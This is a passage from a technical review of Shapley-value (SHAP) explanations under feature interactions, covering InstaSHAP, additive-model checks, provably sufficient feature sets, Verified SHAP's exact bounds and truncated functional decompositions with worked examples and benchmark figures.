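$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\;|T| \le k} g_T(x_T)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the expected output given $x_S$, minus the mean output, and $S$ is a random coalition drawn with the weights of Kernel SHAP. An ordinary additive model only has to match the full output, so training can move part of an interaction into a main effect without any penalty. Here a component counts only when all its features are in $S$, and the components inside every coalition have to add up to what that coalition predicts. After training, splitting each component equally among its features gives the SHAP values, so a single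 evaluation of the model yields all of them.

An earlier method, FastSHAP, trains a network to output the SHAP values directly from the whole input. On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the true values more closely than FastSHAP did, presumably because each of InstaSHAP's components depends on only a few features.

Enouen and Liu also state a theorem that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions. Their argument supports the weaker claim that an attribution is a single component when there are no interactions and generally a mixture of several when there are. The stated theorem can't refer to the attributions at a single input, since the impossibility theorem applies there even to additive models. It also can't refer to the attributions at all inputs together, since with independent features these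 determine every component.

They derive a practical check from it. If an additive model can match the network's accuracy on the same data, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy there, and if it can't, they advise caution. Passing the check isn't enough for conditional SHAP, because they also prove that when features depend on one another, some additive models have interactions under conditional removal. One is the earlier example $x_1 + x_2$ with correlated features, which an additive model fits perfectly. The check works better for interventional SHAP, which always gives an additive feature its own term. Even then, two equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so it is safer to fit the additive model to the network's outputs, which they also mention as an option.

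The table compares additive models with networks in the experiments. For the bird photographs, each component of an additive model takes as input one image patch or a block of neighbouring patches, instead of one or several features.

| Task | Measure | Network | One feature or patch per component | Larger components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals, 13 features | Error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
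| Tree species on a plot of land, 11 features | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird photographs, 37 families | Accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The gap for the bicycle data comes mainly from the interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day. Enouen and Liu present the tree data as a case of redundancy, because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. But redundancy alone wouldn't make the additive model less accurate, since that model can represent $x_1 + x_2$ however strongly the two features are correlated. The tree species must also depend on combinations of features.

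Their conclusion from the bird results, that SHAP loses at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, overstates the problem. The SHAP values of the original network lose no accuracy, because they still add up to its full output minus the mean, interactions included. But they don't show which patches acted together, and the accuracy gap suggests that this matters a great deal for these photographs.

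### Networks built from components

Another option is to build the network from components so that it doesn't need to be decomposed. A neural additive model, which Agarwal and others introduced in 2021, passes each feature through its own small network and adds the results. An any-order version also has small networks for pairs or larger groups of features. The components are visible without a removal operator, but they aren't unique once the model includes interactions. A user who wants main effects in Hoeffding's sense has to separate them from the interactions after training or train with a constraint like InstaSHAP's.

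Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, compared versions of different orders. On the Californian housing data, accuracy rose from 86.2 per cent with single features to 88.9 per cent with all pairs. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, it rose from 66.5 to 67.4 per cent, and on heart disease data with only 61 test patients it didn't change. On the bicycle data they also tested larger groups of features that interact only among themselves. Accuracy was 91.6 per cent with pairs, 91.8 per cent with triples and 93.0 per cent with sets of four. Leaving out interactions altogether therefore lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points on these tables, far less than in the bird photographs.

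They mainly study how interactions affect how much computation a provable explanation takes. They look for the smallest set of features that is sufficient for the predicted class, as in the logic-based critique of SHAP, except that the other features vary by at most 0.1 after standardisation. Without interactions this is easy, because one can compute separately how far each feature could push the score towards the other class, then fix the features with the largest possible effects until the rest can't change the prediction.

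With interactions, components can share a feature but have their worst cases at different values of it. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two components share feature 2. When it is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The sum is always 1, so changing feature 2 can't change the class. But adding up the separate worst cases gives −4, which would wrongly imply that it could. Refaeli and colleagues prove that with interactions, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as it is for networks in general, even if each component uses only a small fixed number of features.

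They offer two ways around this. The first is to add up the separate worst cases, which is safe but can make the set larger than necessary. The second is to restrict the network to small separate groups of interacting features, so that worst cases in different groups can't conflict. On each of nine data sets with 8 to 30 features, the sets found for the grouped networks were smaller on average than those a greedy search found for the same networks. On a German credit data set, the average set contained 31 per cent of the features, against at least 55 per cent for the greedy searches.

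These guarantees cover only slight changes to the other features. When the heart disease features could take any value in their observed range, the average set grew from 29 to 61 per cent of the features.

### Exact SHAP values for networks

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, so a strange attribution may be due to the network or to the sampling. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by computing guaranteed bounds on interventional or baseline SHAP values. It uses a technique from network verification that passes ranges of values through a network's layers to bound its output over a whole region of inputs.

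Their algorithm treats many coalitions at once. It starts with all coalitions in one group and bounds the marginal contribution of a feature over that group. Then it splits the group according to whether some other feature is present, bounds the contribution in each half, and repeats. Suppose that membership of $s$ other features is settled in a group, with $r$ of them present. In terms of players entering a room, the group's weight is the probability that those $r$ are inside when feature $i$ arrives and the remaining $s - r$ are not:

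$$\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

For example, take $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with baseline zero, and assume that the bounds within each group are as tight as possible. The contribution of feature 1 lies between 0 and 1 over all coalitions. After a split on feature 2, the coalitions without feature 2 have total weight 1/2 and a contribution of exactly 0, so the attribution is at most 1/2. Splitting the remaining coalitions on feature 3 gives a group of weight 1/3 where the contribution is exactly 1 and a group of weight 1/6 where it is 0. The attribution is therefore 1/3, and the algorithm finds it without further splitting the coalitions that lack feature 2.

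The bounds become exact as soon as the output is linear within a group, which happens early in some ReLU networks. Boetius and colleagues tested a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a zero baseline and dividing the image into 64 squares. They obtained the exact values for one image in 34 seconds, despite the $2^{64}$ coalitions, because the value function was constant over large groups of them. On tabular data with 100 background rows, they computed exact values for up to 25 features in about five minutes, while the standard program that lists every coalition ran out of memory with more than 20 features. Smooth activation functions can make the exact calculation much harder. On data about mushrooms, it took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with tanh units.

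For 60 features, the algorithm could only narrow each attribution to within 10 per cent of the network's output. This bound is loose, because an equal share for each feature would be less than 2 per cent of the output, so the sign of many attributions could remain unknown. On three other data sets with fewer features, the algorithm found no tight bounds. A single run of Kernel SHAP is faster but gives no estimate of its error. Repeating it 100 times on the mushroom data at the largest feasible sample size took 346 seconds, far longer than the exact calculation.

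For some models, Shapley values can be computed without summing over coalitions. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues study a statistical model that contains all $2^d$ components but builds each one from products of one-feature functions. The contributions of all components of a given size then form a sum of products, such as $ab + ac + bc$ for pairs, and a recursion computes such sums without listing the terms. The computing time grows only with the square of the number of features, but an ordinary network doesn't have the product structure that makes this possible.

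### Stopping at pairs

With 30 features, the decomposition has more than a billion components, of which only 465 are main effects or pairs. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs alone. Whether it is reasonable to stop at pairs depends on how much of the output the larger interactions account for.

*PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) fits a regression tree to each component with up to $k$ features and computes Shapley values from the trees. It was tested on gradient-boosted tree models, not neural networks, using five data sets with 9 to 82 features. With components of up to two features, its Shapley values mostly reproduced about 90 per cent or more of the variation in values estimated by sampling. Gevaert and Saeys infer that the models contain almost no interactions among more than two features, except on one data set, where larger components kept improving accuracy.

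High agreement between the Shapley values of a model and those of its truncated decomposition can overstate how well the decomposition fits the model, because each feature's Shapley value includes only a third of a three-way interaction. For example, let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$, where the features are independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. A decomposition that keeps only the main effects captures 75 per cent of the output variance. The SHAP value of feature 1 is $x_1 + \tfrac13x_1x_2x_3$, and the main effect accounts for 90 per cent of its variance.

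Including larger groups of features also quickly eliminates the time savings. For 1,000 explanations on credit data with 20 features, Gevaert and Saeys needed 12 seconds with pairs, 78 with triples and 371 with sets of four, counting the time to fit the trees. The fastest sampling method took 73 seconds.

How well components with few features approximate a network depends on the kind of data. In the experiments of Ferrere and colleagues, components with at most two features captured most of the output variance on tables with up to 81 features, but main effects missed nearly half of the variance for images of digits. In the bird experiments of Enouen and Liu, additive models with blocks of nine patches were 15 to 18 percentage points less accurate than the network, and only about one point more accurate than those with blocks of four. The gap may come from interactions between distant patches,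 which these models exclude, or from interactions among more than nine patches. Enouen and Liu add that a better design for the additive model might close part of it.
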